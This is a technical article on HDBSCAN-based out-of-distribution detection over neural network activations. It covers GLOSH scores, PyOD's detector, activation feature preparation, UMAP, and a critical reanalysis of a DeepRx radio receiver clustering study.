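The distance $r$ can usually be simplified too. It is never smaller than the core distance of $x$, and the two are equal if at least one of the neighbours counted in the core distance lies in a region at least as dense as the one around $x$. This is normally true for an input on the outskirts of a cluster. The detector then compares the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest reference point with a threshold. The k-nearest-neighbour detectors common in this field use the same distance but usually apply one threshold everywhere, whereas HDBSCAN gives each cluster its own.

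This threshold depends on how far the cluster is from its neighbours, and only indirectly on how spread out the cluster is. Suppose the reference set consists of two groups, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and at 100, 101, 102, 103. HDBSCAN separates them by removing an edge of length 97, so both have a birth distance of 97. The detector accepts an input at 51.5, which is 48.5 away from the nearest reference point, although neighbouring points inside the groups are only 1 apart. It also accepts an input at -90. The low membership strengths, about 0.02 and 0.01, indicate that these inputs fit poorly, but the cluster label does not include that information.

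Clusters that appear deeper in the tree have tighter thresholds. In the second example of the previous section, excess-of-mass selection kept a cluster of seven points with a birth distance of 7, and leaf selection kept two three-point clusters inside it, each with a birth distance of 1.5. An input at 20 is 2.5 from the nearest reference point, at 17.5. Excess-of-mass selection accepts this input, but leaf selection rejects it.

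### Inputs between two clusters

The detector accepts the input 6.5 even though it lies in the middle of an empty gap. When the neighbour count is 1, the birth distance of two clusters that split from each other is the width of the gap between them. The midpoint is half that distance from each cluster, so the detector accepts it. It also accepts every other point on the straight line between the closest members of the two clusters, provided that no unclustered reference point lies nearer. The detector could therefore accept an input whose features mix those of two familiar kinds.

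A larger neighbour count may close the gap, because the new input must then have several reference points within the birth distance, but it doesn't in the nine-point example. With $k = 3$, the third nearest reference point to 6.5 is 4.5 away, and the groups still separate at 7. The membership strength rises from 0.29 to 0.67, because a larger neighbour count lowers the estimated density more inside the groups than at 6.5.

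The result is different if only a few points lie near the gap. Suppose the groups are 0, 0.5, 1, 6 and 13, 18, 18.5, 19. The gap from 6 to 13 is again 7 wide, and the groups separate at 7 for both $k = 1$ and $k = 3$. The midpoint, 9.5, has one reference point on each side at a distance of 3.5, but the third nearest is 8.5 away, so the detector accepts the midpoint with $k = 1$ and rejects it with $k = 3$.

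### When the whole reference set is one cluster

If the reference data form a single dense mass, the user may have to allow the root as a cluster, as described in the previous section. `approximate_predict` doesn't work properly in that case. If the root never splits, the code finds no clusters below it, prints a warning and labels every new input -1, even though HDBSCAN has put reference points in a cluster.

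If the root splits but HDBSCAN still selects it, the function makes the opposite error and accepts every input. This happens because the root exists from λ = 0, which makes its birth distance infinite. A detector must then ignore the labels and set a cutoff on a graded score.

### Graded scores

An inside-or-outside label gives the detector one false alarm rate and one miss rate. If the false alarm rate is too high for the application, the user has to cluster again with other settings and measure both rates again. With a graded score, the user can move the threshold without reclustering.

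Membership strength is the most readily available graded score. In the nine-point example, a cutoff of 0.4 accepts new inputs only within 2.5 of a group, so the detector accepts the input at 5 and flags the one at 6.5. But every input labeled -1 has strength 0, so a cutoff on strength can make the detector stricter than the plain label, with more false alarms and fewer misses, but never more lenient. Membership strength also can't rank the inputs labeled -1, so it provides only part of the receiver operating characteristic curve.

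Strength also depends on the densest part of the cluster. If the points in one small clump are ten times closer together than those elsewhere in the cluster, $\lambda_{\text{top}}$ can rise tenfold, which reduces the strength of most other points to a tenth without necessarily changing any labels. Near-identical recordings in the reference set might produce such a clump.

### GLOSH

GLOSH, short for Global-Local Outlier Scores based on Hierarchies, is the outlier score in the framework that Campello, Moulavi and colleagues published in 2015. As Ghosh and colleagues define it, the score compares the density at a point with the highest density in the closest cluster:

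$$\Gamma(x) = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(C_x) - \lambda(x)}{\lambda_{\max}(C_x)} = 1 - \frac{\lambda(x)}{\lambda_{\max}(C_x)}$$

Here $C_x$ is the last cluster that $x$ belonged to before it fell out, and $\lambda(x)$ is one divided by the core distance of $x$. $\lambda_{\max}(C_x)$ is the highest level that any point reaches in $C_x$ or in a cluster beneath it. Points in the densest part of a cluster score close to 0, and isolated points score close to 1.

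The point 25 last belonged to the root, and the groups beneath the root persist until λ = 1. The point's score is therefore 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92. The eight grouped points score 0.

Release 0.8.27 of the library gives a different result. Its tree code (McInnes, *hdbscan tree*) takes the root's own splitting level, 1/7, as the maximum in this example, so 25 scores only 5/12. A user described the underlying fault on GitHub, with a plot in which points between clusters looked too anomalous compared with distant points.

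GLOSH is meant for points that took part in the clustering, but the library has a second function, `approximate_predict_scores`, that applies the same formula to new inputs. It attaches each input to a reference point $p$ as before and uses $1/r$ as the input's density level. Its code does include the clusters beneath the root.

For new inputs, a threshold on the score is again a threshold on distance. Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be one divided by $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the shortest mutual reachability distance in the cluster. A score above $t$ then means that

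$$r > \frac{\varepsilon_{\min}}{1 - t}$$

With $t = 0.8$, the detector flags inputs at more than five times that shortest distance. In the example of two groups 97 apart, it would accept inputs up to 5 away instead of 97. The score increases with distance, so it can also rank the inputs that the label rejects.

The user still has to choose a score threshold. The example in hdbscan's *Outlier Detection* flags the points above the 90th percentile of the scores. On a reference set of ID inputs, this gives a false alarm rate of about 10% by construction, and the 95th percentile would give about 5%. Setting the threshold on held-out ID inputs would be safer, since the library computes scores slightly differently for new inputs than for reference points. The flagged points in the documentation's example include some at the edge of very dense clusters, because even a short distance raises the GLOSH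 score when the cluster is tight.

GLOSH is also sensitive to the neighbour count. Ghosh and colleagues added three kinds of artificial outliers to a two-dimensional data set with banana-shaped clusters: scattered distant points, points close to the clusters, and small clumps. At low neighbour counts, several outliers of each kind scored lower than ordinary points. A count that was too high also caused errors for the outliers close to the clusters. Ghosh and colleagues propose a way to choose the count automatically.

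### Soft membership vectors

The library can also return a list of probabilities for each input, one for each selected cluster. For a new input, the code computes two measures for every cluster. One reflects the input's distance to the cluster's exemplars, the points that last longest in its densest parts, and the other reflects the input's place in the condensed tree. The code multiplies the two measures for each cluster, scales the products to add up to 1, and then multiplies them all by an estimate of the probability that the input belongs to any cluster.

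Only this last factor makes the sum of the vector's entries less than 1, so a detector should use the sum rather than the maximum. An input with the entries 0.3 and 0.3 has a higher sum than one with 0.5 and 0, but a lower maximum.

These vectors are less established than the labels, and the hdbscan documentation calls the feature "still somewhat experimental". The code also weights the two measures differently for new inputs and for reference points, so the same input can get different entries depending on which function processes it. The *membership_vectors* function in fast_plscan, a related clustering library, also attaches new inputs to the nearest reference point by mutual reachability.

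### The score in PyOD

Gao's *Source code for pyod.models.hdbscan* implements a detector for PyOD, a Python library of outlier detectors. It scores each reference point as one minus its membership strength, so unclustered points score 1. To score a new input, the detector finds its nearest reference points, as many as the minimum cluster size, and averages their scores, giving closer points more weight. It does not place the new input in the HDBSCAN tree.

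The weights always add up to 1, however far away the neighbours are, so the score does not reflect that distance. If the nearest reference points all lie deep inside a cluster, the new input scores 0 even if it is far from them. The table shows the effect on the nine points, with a minimum cluster size of 3. For the label, strength and GLOSH score, neighbours are counted as in the first table.

| New input | Label | Membership strength | GLOSH score | PyOD score |
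|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6.5 | Accepted | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 21 | Rejected | 0 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| -100 | Rejected | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

PyOD gives 21 a high score only because the unclustered point 25 is nearby. The input -100 is much further from the data, but it scores 0 because its three nearest neighbours, 0, 1 and 2, all score 0. Averaging the neighbours' scores may be adequate for inputs that resemble the reference set, but it is poorly suited to OOD detection because OOD inputs may be far from all reference points. The default threshold also treats 10% of the reference set as outliers, which is too many if the set contains only ID inputs and the user wants fewer false alarms.

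### Clustering again with the new inputs

Instead of keeping the tree fixed, one can add the new inputs to the reference set and run HDBSCAN again. The library's documentation recommends this to users who want to know how the new points would actually cluster, as does the documentation for *approximate_predict* in RAPIDS, which has a version of HDBSCAN for graphics processors. This requires repeating the whole clustering, and it has a serious drawback for a detector, because similar OOD inputs can form their own cluster.

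Suppose two new inputs arrive at 24 and 26. Against the fixed tree, their mutual reachability distances to the nearest reference points are 11 and 12. Both exceed 7, so the detector rejects them. If HDBSCAN clusters all eleven points again with a minimum cluster size of 3, the points at 24, 25 and 26 form a cluster. The detector then accepts both new inputs, along with the old stray point at 25. The more such inputs arrive, the more stable their cluster becomes. Adding inputs one at a time avoids this only if the detector removes each one before testing the next.

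Adding an input to the reference set can also change the result for other inputs. For example, adding an input at 5 reduces both the longest step between the two groups and their birth distance from 7 to 5. The detector would then reject an input at -6, which it accepted before.

The documentation advises users to retrain periodically because data drift over time. For a detector, the added inputs should come from a checked source. If the detector adds every input it accepts, its boundary can move outwards. For example, with a birth distance of 7, the nine-point detector initially accepts -6 but rejects -12 and -18. Once -6 is in the reference set, it accepts -12, and once -12 is added, it accepts -18, and so on.

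## How activations are prepared for clustering

HDBSCAN takes one feature vector per input, but a convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned filter across the input. In the radio receiver that Tuononen and colleagues studied, the layer labelled B1-PRE has 64 channels of 14 × 192 positions, or 172,032 numbers per input. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a common image network, outputs 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 numbers. The detector's designer has to decide how much of this output to keep.

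### Why raw activations defeat the clustering

The simplest feature vector concatenates all the activation values. Tuononen and colleagues tried this on 40,000 receiver inputs in the first version of their paper. Ten runs finished, and all of them left every input unclustered. One of these used a middle layer (B3-POST) and nine used a layer near the output (OUT-POST). Another run, on B1-PRE, had produced no result after 341 hours. They did not establish why, but comparing every pair of such vectors takes about 138 trillion subtractions.

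They think the ten failures probably come from the curse of dimensionality, the tendency of distances to become alike as the number of coordinates grows. Suppose that each of $d$ coordinates is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of $d$ squared differences, each with a mean of 2 and a variance of 8. The mean of the sum is $2d$, but its standard deviation is only $\sqrt{8d}$. For the distance itself, this gives

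$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

Distances between points with 100 coordinates typically vary by about 7% around their mean. With 172,032 coordinates, they vary by 0.17%, so almost all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart.

HDBSCAN relies on differences between short and long distances to find clusters. When all the mutual reachability distances are nearly equal, points tend to fall out of the root cluster one at a time, so the root cluster never splits and HDBSCAN selects no clusters by default.

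Real activations are not independent, since neighbouring positions in a grid tend to respond alike, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. Many coordinates can also be harmless if the groups are distinct enough, as in one of the article collections that Campello and colleagues clustered. But raw grids have two more drawbacks:

- **Position.** Take a channel with four positions. A feature at the first position gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and the same feature at the last gives (0, 0, 0, 1). These vectors are 1.41 apart, while each is only 1 away from an input without the feature.
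- **Scale.** A channel that ranges from 0 to 10 can contribute 100 times as much to a squared distance as one that ranges from 0 to 1.

The receiver runs that used raw activations had all of these problems, so they can't show how much of the failure was due to the number of dimensions.

### One average per channel

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, introduced the preparation method that the receiver study took as its baseline. They wanted to find out what a layer has learned by looking at groups of inputs that it treats alike, and did not test OOD detection. Their method has four steps:

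1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Replace each channel with its mean over all positions.
3. Divide each channel's mean by the largest absolute value it takes for any input in the set.
4. Cluster the results with HDBSCAN, using Euclidean distance, leaf selection and a minimum cluster size of 5.

If $a_{i,u,q}$ is the activation for input $i$ in channel $u$ at position $q$, and the channel has $Q$ positions, steps 2 and 3 compute

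$$\bar{a}_{i,u} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} a_{i,u,q}, \qquad \hat{a}_{i,u} = \frac{\bar{a}_{i,u}}{\max_j \left|\bar{a}_{j,u}\right|}$$

Averaging removes the position of a feature and shortens the vector, from 172,032 numbers to 64 for B1-PRE. Scaling makes values comparable across channels. It only divides, so an activation of zero stays at zero. Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to preserve zeros because they mean that the feature is absent.

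Scaling each channel by its largest value makes the channel's scale depend on one extreme input. If a channel's mean is 10 for one input and between 0 and 1 for all the others, scaling puts the others between 0 and 0.1, so the channel hardly affects the distances between them. A detector has to scale new inputs with the reference set's constants, so an OOD input can have values above 1, which helps distinguish it from the reference inputs.

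Bäuerle and colleagues still found some clusters in their image networks without the averaging step, though fewer than with it. The complete failure on the receiver's raw activations therefore does not extend to every network. Averaging also does not guarantee good coverage. Tuononen and colleagues found no public code for the method, so they rebuilt it. At the recommended settings, their version left 73% to 95% of ImageNet photographs unclustered.

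### What the average discards

Two inputs can have the same channel mean even if one contains a faint feature everywhere and the other a strong feature in a single place. Bäuerle and colleagues also tried summarizing each channel by its maximum, by its minimum and maximum, and by its mean and standard deviation. In an early layer of the image network Inception V3, clustering on the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background in the same cluster as pictures that merely contained white areas. Clustering on the mean and standard deviation put most of the white-background pictures in their own cluster.

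Many image classifiers average each channel of the last convolutional layer before computing class scores, which discards the channel's maximum and standard deviation. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested in *DAVIS* whether these statistics help with OOD detection. DAVIS replaces the mean with the maximum, or with the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then computes the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated class scores, which tends to be higher for ID inputs. The table gives the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, averaged over six OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

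| Network and ID data | Mean | Maximum | Mean plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.6% | 18.2% | 21.1% |
| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | 28.3% | 29.2% | 32.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.4% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| EfficientNet-b0, ImageNet | 81.5% | 57.0% | 48.4% |

The gain is large in three of these cases, but on MobileNet-v2 both replacements did slightly worse than the mean. In EfficientNet-b0, the channel means of ImageNet photographs and texture pictures overlapped heavily, while their maxima and standard deviations stayed separate. Using a channel's median or entropy instead often gave a miss rate above 95%.

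These results show that the maximum and the spread carry information about OOD inputs. They don't show that clustering can use it, because Hassan and colleagues tested only scores based on the classifier's output and left distance-based and density-based detectors to future work. A classifier's last layer weights each channel by how useful it is for classification, but HDBSCAN weights every coordinate equally, so extra statistics from uninformative channels add noise to every distance it computes.

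### Density estimates in place of averages

Tuononen and colleagues replaced the single mean with a description of how a channel's activations are distributed over its positions. They first standardise every activation:

$$z_{i,u,q} = \frac{a_{i,u,q} - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}$$

Here $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $u$ over all inputs in the set. The z-score is the number of standard deviations an activation lies above or below the channel's mean. One extreme input affects this scaling less than it affects scaling by the maximum, but an absent feature no longer has the value zero.

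The second step turns the $Q$ z-scores of one input and one channel into a smooth curve. A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each value and averages them:

$$\hat{f}_{i,u}(z) = \frac{1}{QH}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} K\left(\frac{z - z_{i,u,q}}{H}\right), \qquad H = Q^{-1/5}$$

$K$ is the standard normal density. The bandwidth $H$ sets the width of each bell curve and is about 0.21 for the receiver's 2,688 positions.

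The third step samples the height of the curve at ten evenly spaced points from −2.576 to 2.576, which contains 99% of a standard normal distribution. The formula puts these points 0.572 apart, but an appendix to the paper gives the spacing as 0.515, which would fit eleven points, so anyone repeating the work has to choose between them. Concatenating the ten heights from each channel gives the feature vector $g_i$, which has 640 numbers for B1-PRE, ten times as many as the baseline.

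The last step compares two vectors with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$D(x_i, x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left( g_{i,k} \ln\frac{2g_{i,k}}{g_{i,k}+g_{j,k}} + g_{j,k} \ln\frac{2g_{j,k}}{g_{i,k}+g_{j,k}} \right)}$$

Each term compares a density value with the average of the two inputs' values at the same point. The distance is zero when the vectors are identical and is the same in both directions.

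Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 over the reference set. Input A has the activations 2, 2, 4 and 4, and input B has 0, 0, 6 and 6. Both average 3, so the baseline method gives them the same feature and a distance of zero. However, their z-scores are different. A has −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and B has −1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. With four values, the bandwidth is 0.76. Both curves are symmetric, so each row of the table covers two sampling points.

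| Sampling points | Density for A | Density for B |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.286 | 0.407 | 0.089 |
| ±0.859 | 0.288 | 0.186 |
| ±1.431 | 0.134 | 0.262 |
| ±2.004 | 0.038 | 0.211 |
| ±2.576 | 0.006 | 0.096 |

For these values, the formula gives a distance of 0.51. If the two curves did not overlap at all, the distance would be about 1.09. This is above the limit of 0.83 for true probability distributions because the ten heights add up to about 1.7 instead of 1, and the formula does not rescale them.

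Because of this limit, if an input pushes a channel far beyond 2.576 at every position, all ten heights are close to zero, whether the activations lie 5 or 50 standard deviations out. The channel then adds about 0.6 to the squared distance from an ordinary input. A difference in spread like the one between A and B adds about 0.26, so three such ordinary differences outweigh one extremely abnormal channel. In the baseline method, the distance keeps growing with the activation. The density features should therefore be better at detecting OOD inputs that moderately alter many channels than inputs that drastically alter one.

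Both methods also lose the spatial relation between channels. Two filters that respond at the same place give the same features as two filters that respond equally strongly in different places.

The revised method changes the scaling, the summary and the distance together. It accepted far fewer OOD inputs than the original in Tuononen and colleagues' detection test, but they didn't test the changes separately, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

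### Which layer to use

There is little evidence on which layer makes the best detector. Bäuerle and colleagues found that earlier layers generally give fewer clusters, which are harder to interpret. They suggest that early layers respond to simple properties such as colours and line segments, which pictures of the same kind of object combine in many different ways. On simple images, an early layer can be enough to find meaningful clusters. For example, the first convolutional layer of a digit classifier separated images of the digit 1 by whether it leaned left, stood upright or leaned right.

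Late layers have the opposite weakness for a detector because their clusters follow the network's predictions. In the output layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, a cluster of dogs also contained a bird and a horse that the network had misclassified as dogs. An OOD input that the network confidently classifies as a dog could land in the same cluster.

The share of inputs that HDBSCAN assigns to a cluster does not change steadily with network depth. Using the density features, excess-of-mass selection and a minimum cluster size of 5, Tuononen and colleagues found that HDBSCAN left 6,885 of 40,000 inputs unclustered on B1-PRE, 1,767 on the middle layer B3-POST and 21,420 on OUT-POST. They report detection results only for B1-PRE, so it is unknown whether the layer with the fewest unclustered inputs would also give the best detection.

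Another way to judge a layer is to train a second network to predict a property of the input from the layer's activations. Tuononen and colleagues did this for delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the echoes of a radio signal arrive and is the property that distinguishes their OOD signals. In every layer they tested, the predictions stayed close to the average, so the activations seem to hold little usable information about ordinary delay spreads. The much longer delay spreads of the OOD signals could still have a visible effect, since they may disturb the receiver in other ways.

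### Reducing the dimensions with UMAP

A common way to handle high-dimensional feature vectors is to project them into a few dimensions before clustering. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) does this by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranging the points in the smaller space so that linked points stay close together. It assumes the data are evenly spread and rescales distances locally to fit that assumption. This is a drawback when the next step is HDBSCAN, which relies on differences in density.

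Tuononen and colleagues projected the receiver features to 5, 10 and 15 dimensions. The results changed abruptly with the minimum cluster size. The table shows some of these results for B1-PRE with density features, excess-of-mass selection and 5 dimensions.

| Minimum cluster size | Unclustered inputs (of 40,000) | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21,620 | 579 |
| 9 | 15 | 2 |
| 11 | 19,279 | 236 |
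| 13 | 21,222 | 218 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 17 | 19,950 | 142 |

At sizes 9 and 15, excess-of-mass selection kept the two clusters from the root's first split, which together held nearly every input. At the other sizes, it chose many small clusters further down the tree. A detector built at size 17 would probably flag about half of all ID inputs, while one built at size 15 would start from two clusters that cover nearly the whole reference set.

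UMAP also made the clusters harder to interpret. On OUT-POST, with a minimum cluster size of 5, HDBSCAN found 139 clusters without UMAP and 1,176 after UMAP reduced the activations to five dimensions. The 139 clusters lay mostly at the two ends of the signal-to-noise range, while the 1,176 had no clear physical interpretation. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP tears continuous data into separate pieces, a known fault of the method, but they did not test this directly.

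UMAP sometimes made it possible to cluster raw activations. With 15 dimensions and a minimum cluster size of 3, HDBSCAN left only 116 of the 40,000 B1-PRE inputs unclustered, but with a minimum size of 5 it left 25,857. In two-dimensional UMAP plots, raw activations from the other two layers formed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, so their structure was gradual rather than divided into separate groups. Tuononen and colleagues ultimately used UMAP only for plots.

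Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) took a more favourable view of UMAP in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They grouped the images that each classifier had misclassified to estimate how many distinct faults it had. They reduced the image features with UMAP, clustered them with HDBSCAN and obtained between 85 and 187 clusters per classifier. Only 3% to 9% of the misclassified test images remained unclustered.

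The clusters were rated with two scores that run from −1 to 1. The silhouette score compares distances within and between clusters, and DBCV (density-based clustering validation) compares densities within and between them. The silhouette scores were between 0.64 and 0.75, and the DBCV scores between 0.53 and 0.74. On the receiver's B1-PRE layer without UMAP, DBCV was 0.06 for the baseline features and 0.01 for the density features.

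The high scores are weak evidence of how a tested network arranges its own activations, because the features came from VGG-16, a separate image network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also added the true and predicted class of each image as features, although a detector doesn't have the true class of a new input. Ten classes allow 90 combinations of a true class and a wrong prediction, so these two features alone could produce many distinct groups.

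The choice of settings also favours high scores, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several configurations of UMAP and HDBSCAN and kept those that scored best, after also inspecting the clusters by hand. One setting controls how tightly UMAP may pack points together, so scores computed on the projected points would partly measure that packing. Judging the original features would require computing the scores on the unprojected vectors, using the cluster labels found after projection. The study's heat maps are better evidence about the features because they display the image features themselves, and in most of the clusters inspected the images shared a visible pattern.

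In the receiver data, the highest persistence of any OUT-POST cluster, on the library's scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 without UMAP to 0.52 with UMAP reduction to five dimensions, even though the clusters lost their physical interpretation. The maximum has more chances to be high among 1,176 clusters than among 139, but a user who relied on it would have picked the less meaningful result.

A detector that uses UMAP must also project each new input. UMAP places a new point according to its nearest reference points and again rescales the distances locally. An input far from all the reference points can therefore be placed close to some of them in the projection, and HDBSCAN may then accept it as in-distribution.

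## What the radio receiver experiment measured

Tuononen and colleagues clustered the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals, then checked which new signals fell inside the clusters. Some of the new signals had echoes spaced much more widely than any in the training data. The results below come from the first version of their paper, published in May 2025.

### The receiver and its signals

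In the simulated system, a phone sends data to a base station in half-millisecond blocks. Each block is a grid of 14 time steps and 192 frequencies, and each cell of the grid holds one complex number, called a symbol. A data symbol carries four bits. For time step $i$ and frequency $j$, Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen (2020), in *DeepRx*, describe what the base station receives as

$$y_{ij} = H_{ij}\, x_{ij} + n_{ij}$$

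Here $x_{ij}$ is the symbol the phone sent, $n_{ij}$ is noise, and $H_{ij}$ is the radio channel's effect on the signal's strength and phase. The receiver has to recover $x_{ij}$ from $y_{ij}$ without knowing $H_{ij}$.

A conventional receiver does this in stages. The phone fills a few cells with pilots, symbols the receiver knows in advance, so the receiver can estimate $H_{ij}$ there and interpolate to the other cells. It then reverses the effect of the channel and works out the bits. DeepRx replaces these stages with one convolutional network. It takes the received grid, the pilots and the rough channel estimates at the pilots as input, and outputs a number $L$ for each bit, where $1/(1+e^{-L})$ is the estimated probability that the bit is 1. Honkala and colleagues found that DeepRx outperformed conventional receivers, probably because it also gets information about the channel from the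 data symbols. The clustering experiment used a simpler version of DeepRx, taken from *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios* (Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki, 2024).

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is one of the two signal properties that matter most for the experiment. It compares the signal's power with the noise's power on a logarithmic scale. At −10 dB the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, and at 25 dB the signal is about 316 times as strong as the noise.

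Delay spread, the spacing of a signal's echoes in time, depends on differences in path length. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in 1000 nanoseconds (ns), so a delay of 300 ns between two echoes means one path is 90 metres longer than the other. Two echoes that arrive a time $\tau$ apart reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others, in a pattern that repeats every $1/\tau$ in frequency. The grid covers 5.76 MHz, so the pattern repeats 1.7 times for a 300 ns delay and 5.8 times for a 1000 ns delay. Real channels have many echoes of different strengths, but a longer delay spread generally makes $H_{ij}$ vary faster from one frequency to the next.

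### The reference set and the two test sets

Tuononen and colleagues simulated 40,000 reference inputs, each a complete grid. They drew the SNR, the delay spread and the Doppler shift (the change in frequency that movement causes) at random from the ranges in the table. CDL-A and CDL-E are standard models of how echoes arrive. Only CDL-E includes a direct line of sight between the phone and the base station.

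| Setting | Receiver training | Reference set and ID test | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | −10 to 25 dB | −10 to 25 dB | −10 to 25 dB |
| Doppler shift | 0 to 330 Hz | 0 to 300 Hz | 0 to 300 Hz |
| Delay spread | 10 to 300 ns | 10 to 300 ns | 1000 ns |
| Channel model | Two urban models | CDL-A and CDL-E for the reference set | CDL-A |

The OOD signals had a delay spread more than three times the longest in training. A delay spread of 1000 ns is very long but realistic, according to the channel standard that Tuononen and colleagues cite.

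The OOD set also lacks CDL-E, so the detector might be responding partly to the channel model rather than the delay spread. As a rough check, if half of the reference set's inputs came from CDL-A, HDBSCAN clustered about 93% of those inputs with one set of features and 82% with the other. The detector accepted far fewer of the CDL-A signals at 1000 ns, so the delay spread must account for most of the difference.

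### Detection rates

In the published test, Tuononen and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to activations from B1-PRE, a layer about halfway through the network, using excess-of-mass selection and a minimum cluster size of 5. They compared mean features, which have one average per channel, with density features, which have ten density values per channel.

| Measure | Mean features | Density features |
|---|---|---|
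| ID inputs in a cluster | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| OOD inputs in a cluster | 15.6% | 2 inputs |
| False alarm rate | 8.2% | 21.0% |
| Miss rate | 15.6% | Close to 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.1% | About 89.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts and the share of OOD inputs that it flags. For a yes-or-no detector, balanced accuracy equals the AUROC.

The detector flags OOD inputs, which have a longer delay spread, about ten times as often as ID inputs when it uses mean features and about five times as often when it uses density features.

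Tuononen and colleagues don't state the number of test inputs, so the exact miss rate for OOD inputs is unknown. The two misses would be 0.2% of 1,000 inputs or 0.02% of 10,000. The sample size also affects whether chance could explain the difference in balanced accuracy, which is about 1.4 percentage points. If each test set had 1,000 inputs and the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, and chance could easily explain the difference. With 10,000 inputs in each set, the standard error would be 0.3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

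### Most of the false alarms start in the reference set

HDBSCAN left 1,614 of the 40,000 reference inputs (4.0%) unclustered with mean features and 6,885 (17.2%) with density features. The false alarm rates on new ID inputs were about 4 points higher, at 8.2% and 21.0% respectively, so most of the gap between them was already present in the clustering of the reference set.

The additional 4 points could arise because the reference inputs helped to form the clusters and the test inputs did not. Another possible cause is a difference in channel models. Tuononen and colleagues describe the ID test signals as coming from CDL channels within the receiver's training range, and the CDL family has five models. If the test set included models other than A and E, unfamiliar channel models would have caused some of the false alarms.

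### Whether density features separate the inputs better

Tuononen and colleagues conclude that density features separate ID and OOD inputs more strongly. They take the lower share of clustered ID inputs as a sign that the method handles uncertainty better, because it avoids assigning unfamiliar patterns to a cluster with too much confidence.

The rates show a trade-off instead. Density features nearly eliminate misses but produce more than twice as many false alarms. Which is preferable depends on how common OOD inputs are and how much each kind of error costs. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 inputs are OOD:

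| Result for 10,000 inputs | Mean features | Density features |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs flagged | 84 | About 100 |
| ID inputs flagged | 812 | 2,079 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9.4% | 4.6% |

The density features catch 16 more OOD inputs but also raise 1,267 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing an OOD input is at least about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. If both errors are equally bad, density features are better only when more than 45% of all inputs are OOD.

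The cluster statistics suggest that the extra inputs flagged with density features are not unusually hard for the receiver to decode. If they were, the higher false alarm rate might still be useful. With each kind of feature, nearly all the clustered reference inputs lie in one large cluster. The average bit error rate in that cluster (the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong) is 5.69% with mean features and 5.72% with density features, and the density-feature cluster has about 5,300 fewer members. If those missing inputs had been unusually hard to decode, leaving them out should have lowered the average noticeably. These figures describe reference inputs rather than test inputs.

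It also isn't clear that the features themselves are responsible for the lower miss rate. A stricter boundary around the mean features would flag more inputs, both ID and OOD. If it flagged 21% of ID inputs, it might also catch nearly all the OOD inputs. Settling this would require comparing the miss rates of both kinds of feature at the same false alarm rate, using a graded score such as the distance to the nearest cluster members. Tuononen and colleagues report rates only for the plain cluster labels.

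### One large cluster

Tuononen and colleagues had hoped to find clusters that corresponded to concepts the network had learned, such as particular channel conditions. They found no such groups:

| Measure | Mean features | Density features |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the largest cluster | 38,373 | 33,063 |
| Other clusters | 2, with 6 and 7 inputs | 7, with 5 to 14 inputs |
| Persistence of the largest cluster (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
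| Highest persistence of any other cluster | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The DBCV scores were also close to zero. Tuononen and colleagues consider the small clusters probably spurious.

The large cluster is just most of the reference set. With mean features, its members have an average SNR of 7.50 dB and a standard deviation of 10.10 dB, exactly as in a uniform distribution from −10 to 25 dB. Their delay spreads match a uniform distribution from 10 to 300 ns almost as closely, and about half of the members come from each channel model. The small clusters don't isolate a condition either. With mean features, all 13 of their members come from CDL-A, but their SNR values vary about as widely as those in the whole set.

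### A band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio

The large cluster has a gradual internal structure. Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP to draw the B1-PRE features in two dimensions and coloured each point by its SNR. With mean features, the points formed a single path from low to high SNR. With density features, they formed two paths that joined at low SNR. The channel model made some difference at high SNR, and inputs with a high delay spread lay slightly off the main structure.

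Strong noise hides the detail of the echoes, which would explain why the differences between channels fade at low SNR. Tuononen and colleagues point out that conventional receivers adapt smoothly to changes in SNR, with no thresholds between modes of processing, so a gradual band is also to be expected. UMAP can distort the shape of data, so the plots are weak evidence for the exact number of paths, but the ordering by SNR appeared with both kinds of feature.

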